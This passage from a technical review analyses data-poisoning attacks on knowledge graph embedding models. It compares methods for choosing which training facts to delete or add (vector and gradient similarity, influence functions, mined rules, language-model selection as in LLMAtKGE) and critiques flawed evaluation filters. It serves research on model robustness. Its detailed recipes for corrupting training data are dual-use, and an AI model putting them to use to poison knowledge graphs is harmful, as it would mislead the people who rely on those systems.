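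The researchers measured similarity by dot product, by distance and by cosine, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The choice of measure can change which fact ranks as most similar to the target. Suppose the target's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and two neighbouring facts have the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (3, 3). The dot products are 0.74 and 3.0, so the second fact ranks higher because its vector is long. The cosines are 0.99 and 0.78, so the first ranks higher. On WN18RR, deletions chosen by dot product left DistMult's MRR at 0.89, while those chosen by cosine cut it to 0.25.

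The second kind of score compares gradients. The gradient of the training loss on a fact shows how learning that fact changes the model's parameters. If a neighbouring fact and the target have similar gradients, learning the neighbour also raises the model's score for the target, and deleting the neighbour should lower it. The researchers compared the gradients using the same three similarity measures.

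Influence functions add a correction for the rest of the training data:

$$\phi(z,x) = \mathbf{g}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\mathbf{g}(x)$$

Here **g**(*z*) is the gradient for the target, **g**(*x*) is the gradient for the training fact, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the training data. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (1, 1), fact A's is (2, 0), and fact B's is (0, 1.5). By dot product, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. But if many other facts constrain the first parameter, *H* might be diagonal with entries 10 and 1. A's influence is then 2/10 = 0.2 and B's is still 1.5, so B is the fact to delete.

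Inverting *H* for a full model takes too much computation, so the researchers estimated the result by sampling training facts. This still took the equivalent of one pass through the training data for each target. For 100 DistMult targets on WN18RR, it took 4,752 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for gradients and less than a tenth of a second for cosine similarity.

To add a fact, the attacker keeps the influential fact's relation and the entity it shares with the target, and replaces the other entity with the one whose vector is least similar to its own. If Emil's predicted nationality depends most on (Emil, bornIn, Lyon), the attacker might add (Emil, bornIn, Turin), though the method doesn't require the replacement to be a city. The true birthplace stays in the graph, so the added fact can only counteract its influence.

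### What happened when the supporting facts disappeared

The table gives the MRR after one deletion per target, compared with 1.00 before deletion. Where a column covers several methods, it gives the result for the most damaging one.

| Graph | Model | Random, anywhere | Random neighbour | Best 2019 attack | Similar vectors | Similar gradients | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
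| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
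| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In all eight rows, at least one of the similarity methods, which need less computation, did more damage than the influence function. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the influence calculation is unnecessary. That holds for these estimates, but an attacker still has to know which similarity method to use, since vector similarity failed completely against ConvE on WN18RR.

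According to the abstract, the new attacks improve on the baselines by up to 62%, but the paper does not show the calculation. The number matches the result for DistMult on WN18RR, where the best deletion attack cut the MRR by 75% and deleting a random neighbouring fact cut it by 13%, a gap of 62 percentage points. The same calculation gives a slightly larger gap for ConvE, 65 points. If the comparison is with the strongest 2019 attack instead, the largest gap is 58 points, for ComplEx.

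The examples in Bhardwaj's thesis suggest why one deletion did so much harm on WN18RR. For each of the seven scoring methods in the table, the thesis shows the ComplEx target whose rank fell furthest and the deleted fact that caused the fall. In all seven cases, the deleted fact was the target with its two entities swapped. One target linked the noun "departed", meaning a dead person, to the verb "snuff it" by the relation "derivationally related form", and the training graph held the same link from the verb to the noun. Deleting this reverse link lowered the correct answer's rank by almost 40,000 places in a graph of 40,559 entities.

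WN18RR leaves out inverse relations, but a fact with a symmetric relation can still be in the test set while its reverse is in the training graph. DistMult gives both facts the same list of products, so distance and cosine will always select the reverse if there is one. The thesis does not report how many of the 100 targets had one. If most did, the drops of over 70% show mainly that the models were copying reversed facts, and are weaker evidence of how the models would handle predictions that need more inference.

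This would also help explain the odd result for ConvE. The researchers suggest that vector similarity worked badly because ConvE's lists come from a deeper network. That network processes the head but not the tail, so a fact and its mirror image get different lists. On FB15k-237, where the test facts have fewer obvious mirror images, vector similarity was the most damaging method against ConvE.

TransE's performance fell less on WN18RR, but this does not show that it is more robust, because its targets were a different kind of fact. All 15 use one-way relations such as "has part". TransE handles symmetric relations badly, so it made few correct mirror-image predictions that an attack could disrupt.

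On FB15k-237, the best deletions lowered the MRR by only 0.09 or 0.10 more than deleting a random neighbour did. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of facts around each target. For example, one method picked the fact that J.K. Rowling wrote the story of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* as the main support for ComplEx's prediction that she wrote *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. The choice was sensible, but deleting the fact did not change the prediction's rank, because the two films share a cast, genres and award nominations that also supported the prediction.

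The effect of deletions also depends on the training method. When the researchers trained DistMult with a different loss function, deletions chosen by cosine reduced its MRR on WN18RR to 0.12 instead of 0.25.

Additions did far less harm. On WN18RR, the best ones lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by 11% to 14%, while random neighbouring additions lowered it by 1% to 3%. For TransE, random neighbouring additions lowered the MRR by 24%, and none of the new methods lowered it more. The researchers point out that the influential fact usually had the same one-way relation as the target (for 13 of the 15 targets when they chose by cosine similarity). Swapping an entity in such a fact leaves the hierarchy in place, and TransE can still use it. This explanation is plausible, but 15 targets are too few to test it. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered the MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more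 than random ones, a gap that another training run might produce.

### What symmetry, inversion and composition require

The pattern study starts from three kinds of inference that completion models can learn:

- **Symmetry:** if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X.
- **Inversion:** if X owns Y, then Y is owned by X.
- **Composition:** if X was born in Z and Z is in Y, then X has nationality Y.

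Symmetry, inversion and composition each put a condition on the relation vectors in TransE, where head plus relation should equal tail. A symmetric relation such as marriage needs a zero vector. For a relation **r** and its inverse **r′**, the equations **x** + **r′** = **y** and **y** + **r** = **x** give **r** + **r′** = 0. For composition, **x** + **r**₁ = **z** and **z** + **r**₂ = **y** give **y** = **x** + **r**₁ + **r**₂, so the vector for the relation that links X directly to Y must be the sum of the other two.

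DistMult has no score at which a fact fits perfectly, because longer vectors can always raise the score. In the simple case where every number in the vectors is +1 or −1, the score is highest when the tail equals the head times the relation at every position, since the product of all three is then +1 at each position.

| Pattern | TransE needs | DistMult needs, with entries of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | **r** = 0 | Nothing: any **r** works |
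| Inversion | **r** = −**r′** | **r** = **r′** |
| Composition | **r** = **r**₁ + **r**₂ | **r** = **r**₁ × **r**₂ at each position |

The attack uses these conditions to find relations that the model treats as inverses or compositions. For DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, it looks for pairs of relations whose product is close to 1, which is the same as **r** = **r′** when the entries are ±1. In a trained model the entries can take any value, so the two conditions are no longer equivalent. For example, a weight of 4 would pair with a weight of 1/4, although DistMult scores a fact and its inverse equally when the weights are the same.

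### Raising a decoy above the true answer

Suppose the target is (Emil, nationality, France). The attacker picks a decoy, a false answer such as Italy, and tries to raise it above France. Recording (Emil, nationality, Italy) would not help on a benchmark, because the filtered ranking removes recorded answers from the list. (An attacker on a working system might not face this restriction.) So the attacker adds facts that imply the decoy:

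- For symmetry, the attacker adds (Italy, nationality, Emil).
- For inversion, the attacker adds (Italy, hasCitizen, Emil), if the graph has such a relation.
- For composition, the attacker needs (Emil, bornIn, Turin) and (Turin, locatedIn, Italy).

The symmetry edit makes no sense as a statement, but DistMult gives it the same score as the decoy. Let the nationality vector be (1, 1), Emil (1, 0.5), France (2, 0) and Italy (1, 1). France scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 and Italy scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the model correctly answers France.

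Training on the false fact raises its score by moving Emil's vector in the direction of Italy's and Italy's in the direction of Emil's. A step of size 0.5 takes Emil to (1.5, 1) and Italy to (1.5, 1.25). France now scores 2 × 1.5 = 3, while Italy scores 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.25 = 3.5 and ranks first. The filter does not remove Italy, because the graph records the false fact only in reverse. The example leaves out the effect of the other training facts and any change to the relation's vector.

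The attacker repeats this with a decoy for the other question, (?, nationality, France), which is why each target needs at least two additions.

The researchers tried three ways to choose the decoy. One takes the answer ranked just below the true one, and another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the true answer's. The third uses a soft truth score to find a decoy that breaks the pattern. It converts the model's scores into values between 0 and 1. If *a* is the value of the fact to be added and *b* is the value of the decoy, the soft truth score for symmetry or inversion is *ab* − *a* + 1, and the method chooses the decoy with the lowest score. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the score is 0.19, which means the model rates the fact as plausible in one direction only.

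This can't happen for symmetry in DistMult, because *a* and *b* are always equal. The score becomes *a*² − *a* + 1, which is lowest when *a* is 0.5, so the method picks the decoy the model is least certain about. On WN18RR, it was the weakest of the three symmetry attacks on DistMult, leaving the MRR at 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the least similar entity.

### Which patterns hurt which models

The table gives the MRR on the targets after the additions, using the most damaging of the three ways of choosing decoys for each pattern. The WN18 rows give results for a graph that still contains inverse relations.

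| Graph | Model | Clean | Random neighbour | Best 2019 attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
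| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| WN18 | ComplEx | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

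Attacks that exploited symmetry did the most damage, or tied for the most, in every case except ComplEx on WN18. They cut each model's MRR by 33% to 37% on WN18RR and by 16% to 25% on FB15k-237. (For ComplEx on WN18RR, the paper gives 33%, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.56 is 37%, the figure in the thesis.)

As expected, inversion had little effect on WN18RR and FB15k-237. On WN18 it lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, more than any other attack did, but barely affected DistMult or ConvE.

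Composition edits did no more damage than random ones on FB15k-237. The researchers suggest that models favour shorter patterns, and that each prediction in this graph rests on too many facts for a few edits to change. The examples in Bhardwaj's thesis suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the attack chose poor rules. To change the predicted gender of the singer Bryan Adams, it added that he acted in St. John's University, which has its headquarters in New York City. The attack had picked "acted in" followed by "headquartered in" as the composition that implies gender, so the edit supported New York City as his gender. An attack that uses rules like this can't show whether a model would resist an attack that uses sensible ones.

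### Does one explanation cover all four models?

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* uses the models' scoring functions to explain why symmetry succeeds. According to the paper, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE give a fact and its reverse equal or similar scores, while in TransE the false fact moves the embedding of the target's head entity to a harmful position.

The explanation is sound for DistMult, because adding the reverse of the decoy is equivalent to adding the decoy itself for any relation. Symmetry-based edits also reduced DistMult's performance more than any other model's on FB15k-237 and WN18.

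It works less well for ComplEx, whose formula allows a fact and its reverse to have opposite scores, and for ConvE, which treats the head and the tail differently. Neither architecture forces the model to score a reversed fact highly, but both models can learn from the training data that a relation is symmetric, and WN18RR contains many facts in both directions. Once a model has learned that "derivationally related form" is symmetric, a false fact in one direction is evidence for its reverse.

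The results for ComplEx fit this account. On WN18RR, symmetry edits reduced its MRR by 37%, the same as for DistMult. On WN18, where pairs of inverse relations make learning direction more useful, they reduced ComplEx's MRR by 10% and DistMult's by 39%. If the formula alone were responsible, ComplEx's loss should not depend so heavily on the graph. But the account does not explain why, in some cases in the thesis, symmetry edits badly damaged ComplEx's predictions for "hypernym", a one-way relation. Bhardwaj suggests that the structure of the graph around the targets made those edits effective, and notes that few studies have formally measured which patterns the benchmark graphs contain.

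In TransE, a reversed fact implies the decoy only if the relation's vector is zero, but adding the false fact can move the target's head entity. Suppose the entities lie on a line, with nationality equal to 1, Emil at 0 and France at 1, so that the target fits exactly. If Italy is at 5, the false fact (Italy, nationality, Emil) fits only when Emil is at 6, so training pulls Emil to the right. Once Emil reaches 3, France scores −3 and Italy −1, so the decoy ranks higher. If Italy is instead at −1, the false fact already fits, because −1 + 1 = 0, so adding it moves nothing and Italy still scores −2, below France's 0.

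The soft truth score selects decoys of this second kind, where the reversed fact fits and the decoy does not. On WN18RR those edits raised TransE's MRR from 0.36 to 0.57. The other two ways of choosing decoys lowered it to 0.25 and 0.24. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which does not use symmetry, also lowered it to 0.24, so the harm to TransE seems to come from displacing the head, which many kinds of false fact can do.

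Composition edits also improved TransE on WN18RR, raising its MRR to between 0.53 and 0.57. The researchers argue that because WN18RR contains no compositions, adding some helped TransE on all facts, including the targets. They support this by showing that the decoys' ranks improved too.

Another possible cause, which would also explain the improvement from the symmetry edits, is that TransE needs a zero vector to represent a symmetric relation. Adding zero to the head gives the head itself, so the model would tend to rank the entity in the question first. This would explain why only 3% of the correct answers for TransE's targets ranked first before the attack, even though all the targets were in the top ten. Thousands of new one-way facts could push the relation vectors away from zero and move that entity out of first place. Between 27% and 32% of the correct answers ranked first after the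 composition edits, and 36% did after the symmetry edits chosen by soft truth score. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests this explanation.

### The two kinds of addition compared

Bhardwaj also tested both studies' additions on ComplEx under the same conditions, using the pattern study's targets and two additions per target for the influence, symmetry and inversion attacks. On WN18RR, the best additions built from influential facts lowered the MRR from 0.89 to 0.75, while symmetry additions lowered it to 0.56. On FB15k-237, the best influence additions lowered it from 0.61 to 0.54, and symmetry additions lowered it to 0.51.

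Bhardwaj gives a second reason for the difference, besides ComplEx's sensitivity to symmetry. Additions built from influential facts are meant to lower the true answer's score, but its rank changes only if another answer overtakes it. In the pattern attacks, the attacker chooses that other answer in advance and raises its score. This fits the earlier results for CRIAGE, which also did more damage by raising a false answer.

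## Choosing edits without access to the model, using rules or text

The attacks described so far all use the trained model's vectors. Someone who edits a public graph will rarely have access to them, and may not know what kind of model will be trained on it. Betz and colleagues therefore chose their edits using only the training graph. They learned rules from it, worked out which recorded facts would justify a given prediction, and deleted or altered one of those facts.

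### Working back from a prediction to a fact

The rules come from AnyBURL, which learns them from random walks through the graph. Betz and colleagues kept only three short forms:

$$h(X,Y) \leftarrow r(X,Y)$$

$$h(X,Y) \leftarrow r_1(X,Z),\ r_2(Z,Y)$$

$$h(X,e_1) \leftarrow r(X,e_2)$$

Here *X*, *Y* and *Z* stand for any entity, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for specific entities. Their positions can be swapped, so the first form includes symmetry rules such as marriedTo(X,Y) ← marriedTo(Y,X). Betz and colleagues left out longer rules because earlier work suggested that embedding models represent long paths poorly.

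They ran the rule learner once per graph, for 100 seconds. Meilicke and colleagues reported that after 100 seconds of learning, AnyBURL with its full range of rules ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 57.4% of WN18RR questions, compared with 50.8% for ConvE.

A completion model normally applies rules forwards, from facts to a prediction. Abductive reasoning starts from the prediction and looks for facts that would imply it, given the rules. The general problem is intractable, so Betz and colleagues allowed only one application of one rule. They put the target's head and tail into every rule and checked whether the training graph met the rule's conditions. Among the rules that passed, they chose the one with the highest confidence and used the one or two facts that met its conditions as the explanation.

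In the invented graph of five people, suppose the target is (Emil, nationality, France). Two rules predict it:

| Rule | Confidence | Facts that meet its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| nationality(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y) | 3/5 | (Emil, bornIn, Lyon), (Lyon, locatedIn, France) |
| nationality(X, France) ← bornIn(X, Lyon) | 2/3 | (Emil, bornIn, Lyon) |

The rule about Lyon has the higher confidence because the graph lists two of the three people born there as French. The attacker therefore deletes Emil's birthplace. After that, no rule of the three forms predicts France, but the marriage rule still predicts Italy.

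When an explanation has two facts, the method deletes one at random. If the general birthplace rule had been the stronger one here, the attacker might have deleted (Lyon, locatedIn, France). The rule about Lyon would still have predicted France, so the attack would have failed.

To add a fact, the attacker alters the same explanation, keeping the entity it shares with the target and replacing the other with a random entity that never occurs in that position with that relation. The attacker could add (Emil, bornIn, Italy) or (Emil, bornIn, Carla), but not (Emil, bornIn, Turin), because the graph already records people born in Turin. Betz and colleagues call the added facts senseless statements, and these are about as absurd as CRIAGE's additions. *MaSS* (2023) describes another attack without model access, which instead aims for stealth by adding paths of facts and taking their meaning into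 account.

### A fault in the earlier measurements

Betz and colleagues built on the evaluation code of Bhardwaj and colleagues and found a fault in how it measured damage. A filtered ranking leaves out the other recorded answers to a question, but after an attack, the code's filter no longer included the deleted facts or any test fact that was not a target.

Suppose Emil is the correct answer to (?, nationality, France) and the attacker deletes (Bruno, nationality, France). Bruno then returns to the list of candidates. If the model scores him above Emil, Emil's rank falls even though the model hasn't changed.

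To measure this effect, Betz and colleagues chose deletions for ComplEx on FB15k-237 and changed the filter without retraining the model. The MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.76. When they also retrained the model on the edited graph, it fell to 0.62, so the filter change caused most of the apparent damage. It probably also explains much of the 25% to 37% loss that random deletions seemed to cause on this graph in the earlier study. Variation between training runs can explain only part of that loss.

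The revised procedure keeps the filter unchanged after a deletion and extends it to cover the false facts after an addition. Betz and colleagues averaged five runs and added a baseline in which they retrained the model on the unchanged graph. Retraining alone lowered the MRR by at most 0.02 on WN18RR and by 0.13 to 0.18 on FB15k-237.

### Rules compared with full access

The table gives the MRR on 100 targets per model after one edit per target. Before the edits, the MRR was 1.00 for every model. The full-access column shows the result of the most damaging of seven methods that use the model's vectors or gradients.

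| Graph | Edit | Model | Retraining only | Random neighbour | Best full-access attack | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Deletion | DistMult | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| WN18RR | Deletion | ComplEx | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR | Deletion | ConvE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| WN18RR | Addition | DistMult | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | Addition | ComplEx | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
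| WN18RR | Addition | ConvE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

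On WN18RR, rule-based deletions did as much damage as the best full-access deletions, and rule-based additions did slightly more than the best full-access additions. The comparison favors the full-access methods, because their column shows the best result for each row, selected after the results were known. Cosine similarity, for example, was among the strongest methods against DistMult and ComplEx, but left ConvE's MRR at 0.98. The rules worked against all three models, and choosing an edit took about 0.05 seconds.

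On FB15k-237, no method did much harm. Rule-based deletions lowered the MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining alone did. For ComplEx, deleting random neighbours appeared to do less harm than deleting nothing, so differences of 0.02 are probably noise. Rule-based additions against ConvE did no more harm than random neighbouring ones.

### Can rules explain what an embedding model has learned?

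Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic rules can partly explain embedding models. They reason that training encodes the graph's regularities in the vectors and that rules express the same regularities explicitly, so a fact used by the strongest rule should also influence the model's predictions.

The large effects on WN18RR support this, but they seem to come mainly from the reversed facts that the 2021 deletion attacks also found. In a typical case, the target linked "breakable" to "break" as a related form, and the explanation was the same link in reverse, under a symmetry rule with a confidence of 0.92. Betz and colleagues found that many of the targets were like this, because the procedure selects facts that a model ranks first in both directions. Deleting the reversed fact doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule or just gives both directions similar scores.

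FB15k-237 has more varied rules, but also more evidence for each prediction. For example, a rule with a confidence of 0.76 infers that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro has Japanese nationality because she was born in Tokyo, which is in Japan. The graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor. Betz and colleagues found this backup evidence by attacking the same target repeatedly, each time leaving out the facts they had already deleted.

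Abduction finds facts that are sufficient for a rule to make the prediction, whereas deletion tests whether those facts are necessary for the model to make it. Sawashiro's birthplace is enough for the rule, but the model can probably make the same prediction without it. A failed deletion therefore doesn't show that the fact had no influence on the model. A successful deletion shows that the prediction depended on the fact, given everything else in the graph, but not that the model used it in the way the rule does.

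Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion*, looked more closely at how models combine evidence. One of their cases was the physicist Michael Fisher, who worked at King's College. The training graph recorded that he had studied there and that he had also worked for Leiden University. Two rules, each with a confidence of about 8%, predicted the correct employer from these facts. The researchers removed one or both facts and retrained ComplEx and HittER*, an embedding model based on a transformer network, six times for each version of the graph:

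| Facts removed | Average rank of King's College, ComplEx | HittER* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Studied at King's College | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Worked for Leiden | 31 | 44 |
| Both | 68 | 97 |

Both facts affected the embedding models' predictions, as the rules suggested, and removing both did the most harm. AnyBURL scores a candidate by its best rule, so removing one fact would hardly change its score for King's College. (Zhao and colleagues tested how rule-based models themselves fare under attack.) The two facts also had very different effects on ComplEx, although their rules had nearly the same confidence. An attacker choosing by confidence would have had little reason to pick the more damaging one. This is a single case, and the ranks varied widely between runs.

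Some predictions have no good rule to support them. ComplEx ranked all six Australian states above Australia when asked which place contains the city of Darwin. Darwin is in the Northern Territory, and Meilicke and colleagues suggest that the states scored well because they resemble the territory. AnyBURL ranked Australia first with a confidence of 0.66 and gave no state more than 0.02.

When the same researchers removed every candidate outside AnyBURL's top 100 from the embedding models' rankings, every model's MRR improved on all four graphs they tested. They concluded that embedding models capture nothing that AnyBURL's rules cannot describe. The evidence does not establish this, because a rule may place an answer among a hundred candidates without being the reason a model ranks it first. The experiments better support the narrower claim by Betz and colleagues that rules can often find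 a fact that a prediction depends on, but do not describe how the model weighs it against other facts.

### Judging an explanation by its length and its effect

*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine et al., 2025) separates two meanings of "explanation" that earlier studies often left unclear. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts whose removal, followed by retraining, lowers the predicted answer's rank the most. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that would give the answer almost the same rank if the model were trained only on that set.

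Sufficient explanations are hard to test because a model trained on two or three facts learns no useful vectors. Kelpie, another explanation method, instead copies the facts to other entities and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction for them. For Emil, this could mean adding (Carla, bornIn, Lyon) and checking whether France ranks higher as a prediction for Carla's nationality. This test only considers facts about the entity itself, so it would miss the second step, from Lyon to France.

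Lonardi and colleagues argue that studies should judge explanations by both length and effect. If deleting four facts does more damage than deleting one, the longer explanation is not necessarily better, because it is also harder to understand. They compared several methods on 50 test facts from FB15k-237 that ComplEx ranked first:

| Method | Average facts deleted | MRR | Answers still ranked first | Average fall in rank |
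|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.82 | 72% | 0.58 |
| Zhang and colleagues' direct attack | 1 | 0.89 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 0.88 | 78% | 0.28 |
| AnyBURL rules | 1 | 0.93 | 86% | 0.16 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.97 | 96% | 0.14 |

The rules did worse here than Zhang and colleagues' attack, which uses the model's vectors, but they left only three more of the 50 answers ranked first. The order of the methods also depends on the metric. Kelpie with one fact beats Zhang and colleagues' attack by MRR but comes just behind it by average fall in rank. CRIAGE seems close to the rules by average fall in rank, but a single target accounts for most of that average. Lonardi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several metrics and looking at which predictions changed.

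They also warn that an explanation of a model's prediction does not establish causes in the real world. If a model predicts that a drug treats a disease because of a recorded interaction with another drug, only a laboratory experiment can show whether the interaction matters. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) write in *GRainsaCK* that there is also no agreed way to compare explanation methods, and they offer a software library for running such comparisons under one procedure.

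### Choosing edits from names and descriptions

Rule learners treat an entity's name only as a label, so they don't use the information in names and descriptions. For example, an English speaker can tell that "feverish" and "fever" are related even if the graph doesn't link them.

*Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that proposed DistMult) uses this information to choose edits. The attack turns each fact into a vector using a language model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. It adds information about the graph's structure from random walks, then picks a neighbouring fact that is likely to strongly influence the target. This resembles the similarity attacks of 2021, except that the vectors come from a language model instead of the model under attack.

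In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues class both the text-based attack and the rule-based one as needing access only to the training graph. But the text-based attack also uses what its language model learned from other data, which may help more with English words than with obscure films.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, had a large language model, Qwen3-8B, choose the edit by answering a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains instructions, a worked example, a numbered list of candidates and, in some versions, descriptions of the entities. The language model writes out its reasoning, then returns the number of the candidate it chose.

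The list has to be short because a long one may not fit into the prompt and can leave the model's reasoning alternating between options. For deletions, a second language model, Llama3-8B, turns the target and its neighbouring facts into vectors and keeps the facts most similar to the target, ten of them on FB15k-237. Li and colleagues fine-tuned this filter to judge whether statements from the graph were true. They also gave it TransE vectors blended with those of entities several steps away. The attack therefore uses its own embedding model rather than the one it attacks.

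For additions, the candidates are entities within three steps of the target but not directly linked to it. The filter keeps the 30 most central by each of three centrality measures, which leaves about 46 candidates on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237 after removing duplicates. The language model picks one to replace an entity in the influential fact. In one example, the target linked "feverish" to "pyrexia", the medical term for fever. The deletion attack removed the reverse link, and the addition attack added a version of that reverse link with "unfitness" in place of "pyrexia".

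### LLMAtKGE's results

Li and colleagues allowed one edit per target and chose as targets only test facts that all four of their models ranked first. The table gives the MRR after the edits. Of the methods in the table, only influence functions need full access to the model.

| Graph | Edit | Model | Random | Influence functions | AnyBURL rules | Yang and colleagues | LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
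| WN18RR | Deletion | DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | Deletion | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | Deletion | ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR | Deletion | TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| WN18RR | Addition | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| WN18RR | Addition | ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
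| WN18RR | Addition | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR | Addition | TransE | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | Deletion | TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
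| FB15k-237 | Addition | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | ConvE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237 | Addition | TransE | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

LLMAtKGE's clearest success was in deletions on WN18RR, where it damaged DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE more than any other method did. Among the three attacks without model access, it did the most damage in eight of 16 comparisons and tied for the most in one. On WN18RR, AnyBURL's rules were still more effective than LLMAtKGE for deletions against TransE and for additions against DistMult and ComplEx. On FB15k-237, many of the differences between methods are no larger than those Betz and colleagues found between random edits and retraining without edits.

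The lead on WN18RR is less certain because the table appears to show results from the best prompt for each model, and an attacker without access to the model could not know in advance which prompt that was. Li and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt for these deletions, with and without the worked example and the descriptions. The table's results for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match the version without descriptions, while those for TransE match the version with them. TransE's MRR was 0.66 with descriptions and 0.73 without them.

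The worked example also gives a strong hint by explaining that deleting the reverse of the target is likely to do the most damage. Reverse pairs are the dominant pattern in WN18RR. (The answer printed after this explanation is "3", although the reverse fact is number 1.) Without the example or the descriptions, DistMult's MRR was 0.24 instead of 0.21, so the hint accounts for only part of the advantage over the other methods.

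The comparison with influence functions is doubtful for ConvE. Li and colleagues report an MRR of 0.86 on WN18RR after deletions chosen with influence functions, but Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported 0.22. Li and colleagues' low scores for random deletions on FB15k-237 also look much more like Bhardwaj and colleagues' scores than Betz and colleagues', which suggests that Li and colleagues used the older filter. If so, the table overstates the damage on that graph, and some attacks may benefit from the filter more than others.

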